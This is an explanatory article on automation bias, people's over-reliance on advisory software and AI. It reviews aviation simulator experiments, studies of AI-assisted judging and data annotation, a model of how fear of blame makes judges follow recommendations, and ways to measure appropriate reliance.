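# Automation bias in human decisions supported by advisory AI, in courts and elsewhere

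## What is automation bias, and what is an advisory system?

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than it deserves, and so to miss or discount evidence against it. Psychologists first described it among pilots in the 1990s. It has since become a concern wherever people make decisions with advice from software, which now includes hospitals, benefit offices, police forces, armies and courts.

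Pilots showed this pattern in a flight-simulator study from that early period. They flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The experimenters had reminded them that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. During the flight, the crew-alerting display showed a warning for a fire that did not exist, and virtually all the pilots shut an engine down, according to Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They knew the right rule, had the means to apply it, and were free to disregard the message.

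### Advisory systems and the forms of advice

An advisory system is software that gives a score, recommendation or draft to a person who formally makes the decision. Military and medical writers usually say "decision-support system". *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study of how American military cadets use AI advice, adopts a similar definition, in which a human expert can accept or reject the software's suggestions.

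Under full automation, nobody exercises that power in the individual case. A speed camera that measures a car's speed, reads its plate and posts the fine is fully automated. If the camera sends the picture to an officer who signs the fine, it is advisory, even if the software is identical. The difference lies in the procedure around the software, and one machine can be automated for some decisions and advisory for others. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) pointed out in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* that flight management computers recommend some decisions and carry out others. A person placed between a system's output and its effect in the world is usually called a "human in the loop", even if that person decides very little.

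Advice comes in several forms, which leave the person different amounts of work. A score is a number, such as a risk assessment instrument's estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. The judge still has to work out what a score of seven out of ten means for bail. A label sorts the case into a category, as when an image-reading program marks a scan "suspicious". An alert interrupts the person when something needs attention, and people take its absence to mean that all is well. A recommendation specifies an action, such as shutting down the left engine or refusing a claim. Draft text has become common with language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. An official can adopt a finished decision letter without changing anything, but any sentence in it may contain a mistake.

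The form of an aid's help affects how people respond to it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments up to that date, before language models were used for drafting. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that the review found bias tends to grow when an aid recommends a specific action instead of supporting the person's own analysis.

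### Automation bias and its neighbours

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as the pilots did when they shut down a working engine. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of a pilot flying on autopilot who fails to correct a drift in altitude because no alert sounds, even though the altimeter reading plainly differs from the flight plan.

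Jovchevski and colleagues count a mistake as automation bias only if evidence against the system was available. A pilot who follows a faulty navigation instruction is biased if the instruments show a discrepancy, but has simply received bad advice if there was no contrary sign in reach. They would also exclude at least some errors that people make under an unreasonable workload, since a person without time to check has not chosen to skip the check. They distinguish a weak form of the bias, in which the person never consults the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the person is aware of it and follows the machine anyway. In the case of the false engine fire, pilots who shut the engine down without looking at the other indicators showed the weak form, and any who looked and still shut it down showed the strong form.

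Complacency is an older idea from aviation safety. According to MITRE's research review *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2021), the US aviation incident-reporting system defines it as "self-satisfaction" that can lead to a lack of vigilance. A controller who stops glancing at a monitor because it has been right all morning is complacent, even if the monitor never gives wrong advice. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency arises when several tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not cure it. The word also implies blame, and Alberdi and colleagues (2009) think people use it too readily. They argue that someone who misses a target while using an alerting tool may have made a complicated judgement under uncertainty, which depended on the case, the person's skill and the tool's design. Complacency is therefore one proposed explanation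 for an omission error, which is itself an observable event.

Anchoring is the tendency of a first number or answer to pull later judgements towards it. Suppose a caseworker would have estimated an overpayment at 2,000 euros, but sees the system's figure of 5,000 and settles on 4,000. The caseworker has rejected the system's figure but still moved most of the way towards it. A count of accepted and rejected advice would miss this influence. Any first number can have this effect, including one from a colleague, so anchoring is broader than automation bias.

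The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting machine advice that should have been followed. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing everyone aboard. They say the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgement. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, however, attributes the disaster to a poorly designed computer interface. If the display made the right answer hard to find, the crew missed the system's advice more than they rejected it. A clearer example is a forecaster who sees a model make one bad prediction and ignores the model from then on, even though its record is still better than the forecaster's own.

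Following a system's recommendation is sensible when the system is right more often than the person and nothing in the case suggests an error. A person who refuses in order to show independence will then make more mistakes. Reliance counts as "bias" when it goes beyond what the system's record and the evidence at hand can justify. A low override rate, meaning that final decisions seldom depart from the system's recommendations, is therefore weak evidence of bias on its own. An official who approves 98 recommendations out of 100 may not be checking them, or may have an excellent system. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of which recommendations were wrong.

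### The aviation experiments

By the early 1990s, flight computers were planning routes and diagnosing faults, and the aviation industry had promoted them as a remedy for human error. Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, suspected that the computers also caused new errors. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment in which Mosier's team simulated an engine fire and gave some pilots an automated checklist that advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Of these pilots, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist.

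Mosier and colleagues (1996) defined automation bias as the errors people make when they use automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut. Later writers mostly describe it as a tendency to over-rely on automation, as in the policy brief *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024). By the later description, a person can have the bias even when the machine is right and no error occurs.

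Two years later Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Mark Burdick published a study of pilots trained on "glass cockpits", in which screens replace most dials. By Jovchevski and colleagues' account, more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. The pilots were also likely to "remember" cues they had expected to see but that had not been there. This finding is a reason to be careful with decision-makers' own reports that they checked the evidence, since they can sincerely believe they did and be wrong.

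People overlook things without computers too, so a missed event in an automated cockpit might reflect only ordinary inattention. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) therefore compared people doing the same task with and without an aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what is evidently the same experiment in detail.

Eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target. They also had to press the right button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or gauges entered a red zone. There were 100 of these events in all. Half the students had an automated monitoring aid, a panel that announced events and gave directions for responding. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could miss events or give faulty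 directions, but said that the map and gauges were always accurate. The other half used only the map and gauges. The aid missed six events and, on six other occasions, gave a direction that the instruments contradicted.

| Measure | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the 6 on which the aid was silent | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong directions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | not applicable |
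| Correct responses, of the 88 events on which the aid worked | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Ordinary inattention does not explain the difference in the top row, because both groups faced the same six events with no prompt, and the students who had grown used to prompts missed many times more of them. The 65% for wrong directions has no comparison group, because students without the aid had no directions from it to follow. It is still striking that only one student resisted all six wrong directions and 23% followed every one. The students with the aid did not think it was infallible. On average, they estimated that it had announced about 81% of events, when it had actually announced 94%.

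Over the whole session, participants with the aid outperformed those without it, as the bottom row shows. The published abstract reports the opposite, which holds only for the events on which the aid failed. The aid added about eleven correct responses on the 88 events where it worked and lost about six on the twelve where it failed, if we give the unaided students full marks on the six events where the aided students got a wrong direction. Each failure therefore lost roughly four times as many correct responses as each success added. If those rates held, the aid would stop improving overall performance once it failed on about one event in five, though people might well watch a less reliable aid more closely. In this experiment, the aid improved overall performance even though it led people into errors that they would hardly have made alone.

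The percentages show that the effect exists and can be large under these conditions, but they cannot be used as rates for a hospital or a court. The participants were students earning course credit, and the experimenters built the failures into a single session. The studies with pilots show that professionals make the same kinds of error, but those studies used simulators, where no passengers were at risk.

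### How the problem stands in 2026

Researchers have since extended the concept from cockpits to general-purpose AI. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a synthesis of research that more than 100 independent experts helped to guide. It describes automation bias as relying too heavily on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. The report lists this bias among the risks to human autonomy because it discourages people from reasoning and checking for themselves. It finds evidence of the bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and judges that evidence from work with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025.

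Their main example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, and also when they held a favourable view of AI. This fits the cockpit research closely, since participants could have caught the wrong suggestions. In another example, which fits less well, people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted the opinions in their text, and their own opinions, towards those the chatbot suggested. The chatbot influenced them, perhaps in a worrying way, but an opinion piece has no equivalent of a cockpit gauge to check a suggestion against, so it is hard to say whether the writers gave the suggestions more weight than they deserved.

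Bengio and colleagues write that people show automation bias "in some contexts", and that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is for the result. Many of the proposed remedies come from work on older, non-AI automation. On risks to autonomy more broadly, they report that researchers have little access to records of how people use these systems, and that few studies follow users over long periods. A research review by Romeo and Conti (2025), *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, likewise found that earlier reviews had concentrated on traditional computer-assisted decisions and that work on modern AI in the workplace remained limited.

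## How does advice that binds nobody come to settle a decision?

A judge can disregard a risk score, and an official can reject a recommendation, without breaking any rule. Researchers have proposed several reasons why people follow such advice even when it is wrong. Some involve what the person notices and believes, and others involve the disadvantages of disagreeing. Several reasons can apply in the same case, so the most useful experiments change one and hold the others constant.

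### Attention moves away from the evidence

People doing several tasks at once look less often at gauges that a machine is already monitoring. Researchers studied complacency and automation bias separately until *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* combined them in one model based on attention. In this model, a person need not decide to trust the machine over the gauges. They look at the gauges less because the machine frees them to attend to other tasks, so when it fails, they aren't reading the gauges that would show the problem.

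The students in the flight experiment by Skitka and colleagues also had a tracking task, which gave them good reason to leave the gauges to the aid, and they missed many of the events that the aid did not flag. Attention explains omission errors like these well, but it explains commission errors less well, because a wrong instruction directs the person to a particular engine or gauge and gives them a chance to check it. Someone who looks and still obeys has either failed to take in the reading or given it too little weight.

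People also accept wrong advice when no other task competes for their attention. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave participants one table at a time and one suggested figure to check against it. Participants accepted many of the wrong suggestions, even though they spent about as long on those screens (54 seconds on average) as on screens with a right suggestion (55 seconds). Time on a screen is, however, a crude measure of attention.

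### Checking costs effort

The experiment with 2,784 participants that Bengio and colleagues cite tested four possible influences on how people review AI suggestions, including effort. Beck and colleagues took the idea of testing effort from survey research, where respondents who notice that a "yes" brings follow-up questions become more likely to answer "no". They suspected that people reviewing AI suggestions would likewise favour whichever answer made less work.

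The researchers recruited people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, to extract greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." Participants marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, with the kinds of errors that language models make, so they knew which ones were wrong. A random half of the participants only had to mark wrong figures as incorrect, while the other half also had to find and enter the right figure. Everyone saw ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong suggestion.

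Having to supply the right figure made participants more likely to accept suggestions, whether right or wrong. Overall accuracy was 68% with this extra work and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took. Part of this effect may be harmless, since someone who looks for the right figure will sometimes find that the suggested one was correct.

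A procedure can do harm without increasing the total number of errors if it replaces minor errors with serious ones. Suppose a caseworker reviews a system's recommendations to refuse benefits. Letting a wrong refusal stand may leave a family without income, while reopening a sound refusal wastes an hour.

In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, offering a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference. Half of the participants were promised 75 pence if they finished among the most accurate tenth. People may still accept wrong suggestions to save effort, since the sum was small and most participants had little chance of winning it. Many also lacked the knowledge to do better, which a bonus could not give them in the middle of a task. Participants caught 82% of the errors that involved garbled digits and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the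 errors that required understanding the reporting rules. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it does not show how many of these mistakes people would have made on their own.

Many workplaces have the same imbalance, where approving takes one click but refusing requires a written justification, and employers who set tight time limits make checking even harder. Beck and colleagues ask whether loan officers would also go along with an AI's credit recommendations if rejecting them required extra documentation. Their participants were crowdworkers with nothing at stake beyond a small payment, so the size of the effect in a bank or a benefits office is still unknown.

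### Anchoring and the order of events

Even a person who reads all the evidence carefully can start from the machine's answer and adjust it too little. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested for this anchoring in two experiments with people acting as judges. They modelled the procedure on RisCanvi, which officials in Catalonia use to assess whether prison inmates will reoffend. The officials see the system's assessment and then confirm or modify it, without first having to record an independent view.

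In the first experiment, 150 people from Spain judged three criminal cases. Each case had seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence, though two were somewhat ambiguous. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low; participants could also choose medium. The AI's rating matched the witness statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. About half the participants saw the rating, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own verdict after the rating had disappeared from the screen. The rest gave their own verdict before they saw the rating.

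In the third case, 66.2% of the people who had not yet seen the wrong rating gave a verdict that matched the witnesses, but only 36.8% of those who had seen it did. The advice helped when it was right, since 63.2% of the people who had seen it judged both earlier cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who had not.

These comparisons show that the advice influenced verdicts, but not that its timing mattered, because only one group had seen the advice. Testing the effect of timing requires comparing final verdicts, after everyone has seen the wrong rating. Of the 74 participants who judged first, 49 were right before they saw the rating and only 32 (43.2%) afterwards. Among participants who saw the rating at the start, 36.8% were right, a difference that could easily be chance with groups this small. Deciding before seeing the advice, which many people propose as a remedy, therefore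 did little to protect the final verdict.

Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the machine's wrong rating, and 58 chose the answer that matched the witnesses. The remaining 67 must have chosen "medium". Some of them would have been unsure without the rating, but the fall from 49 right answers to 32 shows that the rating also swayed people who would not have been unsure. In a log of accepted and rejected advice, all 67 would appear to have overruled the machine.

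In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers from several countries rated guilt in nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI was wrong in three of the cases. Agudo and colleagues also removed the ambiguous statements so that participants could easily reach the right verdict themselves. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, the average rating was 28.2 among people who had seen the AI's rating and 18.1 among those who had not. When the witnesses pointed to guilt and the AI to innocence, the averages were 70.8 with the AI's rating and 79.8 without it. The wrong advice shifted the average ratings by nine or ten points but left them on the correct side of the scale. In the cases where the AI was right, seeing its rating made no statistically significant difference.

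Anchoring in the strict sense gives extra influence to whatever comes first. The final decisions do not fit this well. In the second experiment, 29.5% of the participants who saw the AI's ratings first made the right final decision in all three misleading cases, compared with 31.3% of those who gave their own verdict first. But Agudo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, about the carbohydrates in meals, in which people who answered before seeing the advice followed wrong advice less often. Wrong advice evidently influences people, but its influence does not reliably depend on coming first.

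The volunteers also accepted wrong advice less often than one might expect from the record of RisCanvi, whose users disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. The two figures are hard to compare, because RisCanvi's includes every case in which the system was right. Still, officials use the same tool day after day and have to answer for mistakes, and these differences from volunteers could matter.

### Trust learned from a good record

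Users learn to stop checking a tool that is usually right, so its errors, though rarer, become harder to catch. Suppose a clerk decides benefit claims on a system's recommendation. An odd detail, such as a date that does not match, appears in 80% of files where the recommendation is wrong and 10% of files where it is right. A full check takes ten minutes and always finds an error if there is one, while a missed error creates two hours of later work for the office. The clerk checks a file only if doing so saves the office time on average.

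| Per 1,000 claims | System errs once in 10 | System errs once in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 5 |
| Wrong recommendations with an odd detail | 80 | 4 |
| Right recommendations with an odd detail | 90 | about 100 |
| Chance that a file with an odd detail is wrong | 47% | 4% |
| Later work that checking such a file saves, on average | 56 minutes | under 5 minutes |
| Errors the clerk catches | 80 of 100 | 0 of 5 |

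With the less reliable system, an odd detail signals an error almost half the time, so the ten-minute check is well worth doing. With the better system, the same detail is a false alarm in 96 of every 100 files where it appears, so the check takes more time than it saves. Files without an odd detail are not worth checking with either system. The clerk who switches to the better system therefore goes from catching most errors to catching none, without becoming lazier or less skilled.

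Claimants are still better off on the whole, since five errors get through instead of twenty. But the clerk has counted only the office's time. If a wrong refusal also costs the claimant the equivalent of ten hours, checking a file with an odd detail prevents about 23 minutes' worth of harm to claimants on average, and the clerk should keep doing it even though skipping the check would suit the office.

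In practice the clerk does not know the error rates and has to learn them from experience. The chance of seeing no error in the first 50 claims is 78% with a system that errs once in 200, but about 0.5% with one that errs once in 10. The more accurate system will therefore probably look perfect to a new clerk for weeks.

Experiments give this account mixed support. Beck and colleagues first gave half of their participants three correct suggestions and the other half three wrong ones, which had no effect on how people treated the next seven. Three cases may be too few to build or destroy trust. Beck and colleagues also cite studies in which people relied more on algorithms that had performed well, and made more errors with a system when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. Other evidence they cite shows that seeing an algorithm make a mistake triggers algorithm aversion. Trust can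 therefore keep growing if nobody notices a rare error, but users may abandon a good tool if the error is conspicuous.

People can also over-rely on a machine without having an inflated opinion of it. The students in the flight experiment underestimated their aid's record and still missed many of the events it failed to announce. They may have learned a habit of waiting for the prompt, which can persist even when people have only modest confidence in the tool.

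### The authority of machines

Most of these explanations would apply equally well to advice from a human colleague. People may also defer to a machine because machines seem objective or better informed than people. Researchers can test this by keeping the advice the same and changing who gives it.

*Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) reports experiments with members of the public in Japan, where lay judges sit with professional judges and decide both verdict and sentence. One experiment had 1,735 participants and another had 1,731. Each participant read about a killing and chose a point on a scale from 1 (a suspended sentence) to 8 (a prison sentence). The instructions described an experienced judge and an AI trained on a great deal of case law, both with the same information about the defendant. The judge recommended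 prison and the AI a suspended sentence for half of the participants, and the reverse for the other half.

The researchers also varied the motive for the killing. In the first experiment, some participants read about a wife who killed her violent husband to escape his abuse, and others about a wife who killed her chronically ill husband because she was fed up with him. In the second, a son killed his mother either because she was terminally ill and wanted to die, or because he resented pressure to leave the house. Watamura and colleagues expected people to side with the human judge when there were mitigating circumstances, on the theory that an AI cannot understand such circumstances.

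Whether the judge or the AI had recommended prison made no statistically significant difference in either experiment, with or without mitigating circumstances. The story made a large difference, with average sentences of 3.43 for the abused wife and 5.20 for the resentful one, and 3.64 and 5.98 for the two sons.

The result is evidence against a strong preference for either the machine or the judge, but it does not show that people resist advice. Because the two advisers always disagreed, participants who gave both of them great weight would have produced the same averages as participants who ignored both. Distinguishing these possibilities would have required a group that received no recommendation, or one that received two matching recommendations. The researchers also excluded everyone who incorrectly answered a question about the details of the story, which left 787 and 860 people, or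 about half of those recruited. The excluded participants may have mattered, because careless readers might be the most inclined to adopt someone else's verdict.

Other research is mixed on whether people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue that they do, contrary to a long-standing belief among psychologists that people distrust algorithms. They also cite studies in which people relied on friends more than on recommender systems for books, films and jokes. Watamura and colleagues cite a Dutch experiment in which 958 people rated automated decisions more useful than human experts' decisions in important judicial matters, and another in which people trusted a human judge more than an algorithmic one with a divorce.

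Differences between individuals may be more informative than the average. A week before the task, Beck and colleagues asked 1,230 of their participants about their attitudes to AI. Those with favourable views accepted more wrong suggestions, while the sceptics were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics might explain their better performance. Still, the finding suggests that some people give a machine's advice extra authority and others do not, which would help to explain why experiments that average over everyone have produced conflicting results.

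### Blame for departing from advice

A person can read all the evidence, believe the advice is wrong and follow it anyway, because a mistake made against advice has worse consequences for them than a mistake made with it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this idea mathematically in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. One of their examples is a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial.

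The judge can make two mistakes. Jailing someone who would have behaved has a cost *a*. Releasing someone who then commits a crime or misses court has a cost *b*. If the judge puts the risk of trouble at *p*, the expected cost of release is *p* × *b*, and the expected cost of jail is (1 − *p*) × *a*. Release is the better choice as long as its expected cost is no higher than that of jail, which means as long as

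*p* ≤ *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Now suppose the system recommends jail, and that a release which goes wrong against this recommendation costs the judge an extra amount *d*. The judge then releases only if

*p* ≤ *a* / (*a* + *b* + *d*)

If the system recommends release, needlessly jailing the defendant may likewise carry an extra loss *e* for the judge, and the limit becomes (*a* + *e*) / (*a* + *b* + *e*). In all three formulas, *p* is the judge's estimate after taking into account whatever the recommendation reveals about the defendant, so the extra losses change only the judge's stakes and add no information.

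For example, suppose a needless jailing counts as a loss of 1 and a bad release as a loss of 3, and either mistake feels twice as bad to the judge when it goes against the recommendation. The extra loss is then *e* = 1 for a needless jailing and *d* = 3 for a bad release.

| Situation | Highest risk at which the judge releases |
|---|---|
| No extra cost for departing from advice | 1 / (1 + 3) = 25% |
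| System recommends jail | 1 / (1 + 3 + 3) = 14% |
| System recommends release | (1 + 1) / (1 + 3 + 1) = 40% |

If the judge puts a defendant's risk at 20%, release has an expected cost of 0.6 and jail has one of 0.8, so the judge should release. But if the system has recommended jail, the judge feels the cost of a bad release as 6 instead of 3. The expected cost of release rises to 1.2, and the defendant stays in jail. For every defendant whose risk the judge puts between 14% and 40%, the judge does whatever the system recommends, despite being free to reject the advice and perhaps being convinced that it is wrong.

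McLaughlin and Spiess give two grounds for expecting such extra penalties. One is institutional. A doctor accused of malpractice has to show that the treatment followed accepted practice, and a manager who hires a poor employee has an easier time if the screening software approved the hire. These pressures are often lopsided. The mistake is visible when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody finds out that a jailed defendant would have behaved. If only bad releases carry an extra penalty, the advice affects decisions between 14% and 25% and keeps more people in jail.

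The other ground is psychological, and it would apply even if nobody reviewed the decision. Loss aversion is the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. If the judge takes the recommended action as the point of comparison, a mistake made by going against the recommendation counts as a loss. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this form of loss aversion leads to the same choices as their formula. A judge who feels losses twice as strongly as gains would use the limits in the table.

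They also prove that a recommendation can lead to worse decisions than no recommendation. This can happen when the judge knows a good deal about the defendants, the system knows little, and departing from its advice has serious drawbacks for the judge. The judge then departs only when almost certain, so most of what the judge knows goes unused. A judge who faced no such drawbacks and correctly understood what the recommendation meant could never do worse on average with it than without it.

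The model shows what effects such blame would have but doesn't measure how much of it judges actually face. The best evidence here comes from bail decisions in Kentucky. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that recommendations of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, which is consistent with a change in how much blame judges risk for those decisions. The conclusion that blame makes decisions worse also depends on McLaughlin and Spiess's assumption that the judge and the system's designer agree on how bad each mistake is. If a judge cared far too little about needless jailing, pressure to follow the system might improve the results.

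### Lapses of reasoning or sensible responses?

Researchers disagree about how many of these effects should be called "bias". Jovchevski and colleagues are wary of applying such labels to people who work under pressure or uncertainty, as are Alberdi and colleagues. Agudo and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately made their second set of cases easy, reasoning that if wrong advice misled people even on easy cases, that would be clear evidence of a serious problem.

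We can roughly check their numbers against the rules of probability. Participants who had not seen the AI's rating put guilt at about 18 out of 100 when the witnesses pointed to innocence. Suppose we read this as a probability of 18% and treat the AI as an independent source that is right two times out of three, as it was in the experiment. A "guilty" rating then doubles the odds of guilt, which raises the probability to about 31%. Participants who had seen the wrong rating gave an average of 28. In the opposite case, the calculation gives 66%, and participants gave 71. On average, people moved slightly less than they should have under the rules of probability.

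This defence of the participants depends on the AI's rating being independent. If the AI had only read the same witness statements, its rating added no new evidence, and a person who had understood the statements had little reason to shift towards it. The participants did not know what the rating was based on, or how often the AI was right. Many officials are in the same position with the systems they use. Whether it is reasonable for them to shift towards the advice depends largely on whether the system has information they lack, and they may have no way to find out.

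People who follow advice to save effort or avoid blame may be reasoning perfectly well. A clerk who stops checking a very reliable system saves the office time, and a judge who follows a recommendation despite privately disagreeing with it avoids a real penalty. But their mistakes harm other people. A claimant loses a benefit, or a defendant spends months in jail, and these harms count for too little in the decision. Telling the clerk and the judge about automation bias would change little, since they have overlooked nothing. Their employers would have to make checking easier, or stop treating a mistake made against advice as worse than the same mistake made with it.

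## How can too much reliance be measured?

Any office can count how often its staff depart from a system's advice. To tell whether they rely on it too much, the office also needs to know what the person would have decided in each case without the advice and what the right decision was. Experimenters can learn both by asking for an answer before showing the advice and by using cases with a known solution. Outside the laboratory, one or both are usually missing. Officials in Catalonia see RisCanvi's assessment before they record their own view, and nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come to court if released.

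### Measures for yes-or-no decisions

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Override rate | final decisions that differ from the advice ÷ all decisions made with advice |
| Switch rate | first answers changed to match the advice ÷ first answers that differed from the advice |
| Share of right advice adopted | wrong first answers changed to match right advice ÷ wrong first answers that met right advice |
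| Share of wrong advice adopted | right first answers changed to match wrong advice ÷ right first answers that met wrong advice |

Of these four, only the override rate can usually be taken directly from an office's records. It counts an official who would have refused a claim anyway as having followed the advice to refuse it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when the person and the system agreed from the start. The override rate is also a poor guide to accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a tool that is right two times in three and that people follow two times in three. Their accuracy is 100% if they reject only wrong advice, but 33.3% if they reject only correct advice.

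The switch rate, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the "switch fraction", isolates the influence of the advice by leaving out cases where the person and the tool initially agreed. It doesn't measure whether that influence improved the decisions. A switch rate of 90% is good if the tool is right in nearly every disagreement, but alarming if it is right in half of them.

The two shares in the last rows separate good influence from bad when read together, since someone who adopts all advice scores 100% on both. Schemmer and colleagues introduced this pair in 2023 as "relative AI reliance" and "relative self-reliance", which is the share of wrong advice that people resist rather than adopt. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance and found that about half used these measures. Twenty of the 22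 tested lay people or crowdworkers, so the measures have had little use among professionals.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why it matters to measure responses to right and wrong advice separately. In this experiment, adding written explanations to AI advice raised the combined rate at which people followed right advice and rejected wrong advice by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, and there was no sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. When most advice is right, anything that makes people follow advice more often will raise the combined rate.

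Asking people for an answer before they see the advice may make them more careful or more stubborn. Researchers can avoid this problem by providing the advice for a random half of the decision-makers or cases, as a trial of bail decisions in Wisconsin did. Comparing the two halves shows the average effect of the advice but, unlike asking for a first answer, doesn't show which decisions the advice changed.

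Advice from a language model can be hard to classify as right or wrong, because an answer can be partly right. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) counts it as good reliance when a person estimating a number switches to a suggestion that is wrong but closer to the truth than their own estimate. This rule doesn't work for a multiple-choice question, where all wrong options are equally wrong, and it is hard to see how to apply it to a drafted letter.

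### Two officials with similar override rates

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 yes-or-no cases, an official working alone would be right in 7,000 and the tool in 8,500. If their errors are independent, both are right in 5,950 cases and both are wrong in 450. They disagree in the other 3,600. The tool is right in 2,550 of these and the official in 1,050.

Ana and Ben are officials with this same record. When Ana disagrees with the tool, she switches to its answer 80% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. Ben switches in 90% of the disagreements where the tool is right and in 40% of those where it is wrong.

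| Who decides | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice adopted | Override rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official alone | – | – | – | 7,000 |
| Ana with the tool | 80% | 80% | 7.2% | 8,200 |
| Ben with the tool | 90% | 40% | 8.85% | 8,875 |
| Tool alone | – | – | – | 8,500 |

Ana and Ben override the tool at almost the same rate, but Ana makes 300 more mistakes than the tool would make alone, while Ben makes 375 fewer. A manager who looked only at override rates would miss this difference.

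In a yes-or-no case, an override is right exactly when the tool is wrong, so a person improves on the tool only if more than half of their overrides are right. Ben is right in 630 of his 885 overrides (71%), and Ana in 210 of her 720 (29%). An office could estimate this percentage for its own staff by re-examining a sample of overridden cases, if it can establish the right answers. It would also have to re-examine a sample of accepted advice to find the errors its staff missed.

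Published rates of "over-reliance" need careful reading because researchers divide by different totals. Ana switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 840 cases, which is 80% of the cases in which she was right and the tool was wrong. Some researchers count every wrong recommendation that the person ends up agreeing with, including the 450 cases in which Ana had made the same mistake herself, which makes her rate 86%. A formula that Raees and Papangelis print divides the 840 by all the cases in which she and the tool disagreed, which gives 23%.

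### Weight of advice

For estimates on a scale, such as a sum of money or a percentage risk, the usual measure is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a caseworker would have put an overpayment at 2,000 euros, but settled on 4,000 after seeing the system's figure of 5,000. The caseworker moved 2,000 euros across a gap of 3,000, so the weight of advice is 2,000 / 3,000, or 0.67. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

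People usually give advice less than half the weight in their decisions. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way from their own estimate to the advice when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested expertise.

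Whether such a weight is too high depends on how good the advice is. If the person's errors and the tool's are independent and neither leans in one direction, the weight that gives the smallest average squared error is

*h*² / (*h*² + *t*²)

where *h* is the typical size of the person's error and *t* that of the tool's. With equally good estimates, the best weight is 0.5. With a tool whose errors are half as large as the person's it is 0.8, and with one whose errors are twice as large it is 0.2. A person who always moves 40% of the way is therefore too stubborn with the good tool and too trusting with the bad one.

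An average weight can also describe behaviour that nobody showed. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) point out in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* that someone who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it completely 30% of the time has an average weight of 0.3 without ever compromising. Earlier research had found clusters of weights at 0, 0.5 and 1. In their own experiment, 89 people estimated the proportions of blue and orange in a display and then saw a machine's estimate. A simple average of the two estimates best described most participants' behaviour.

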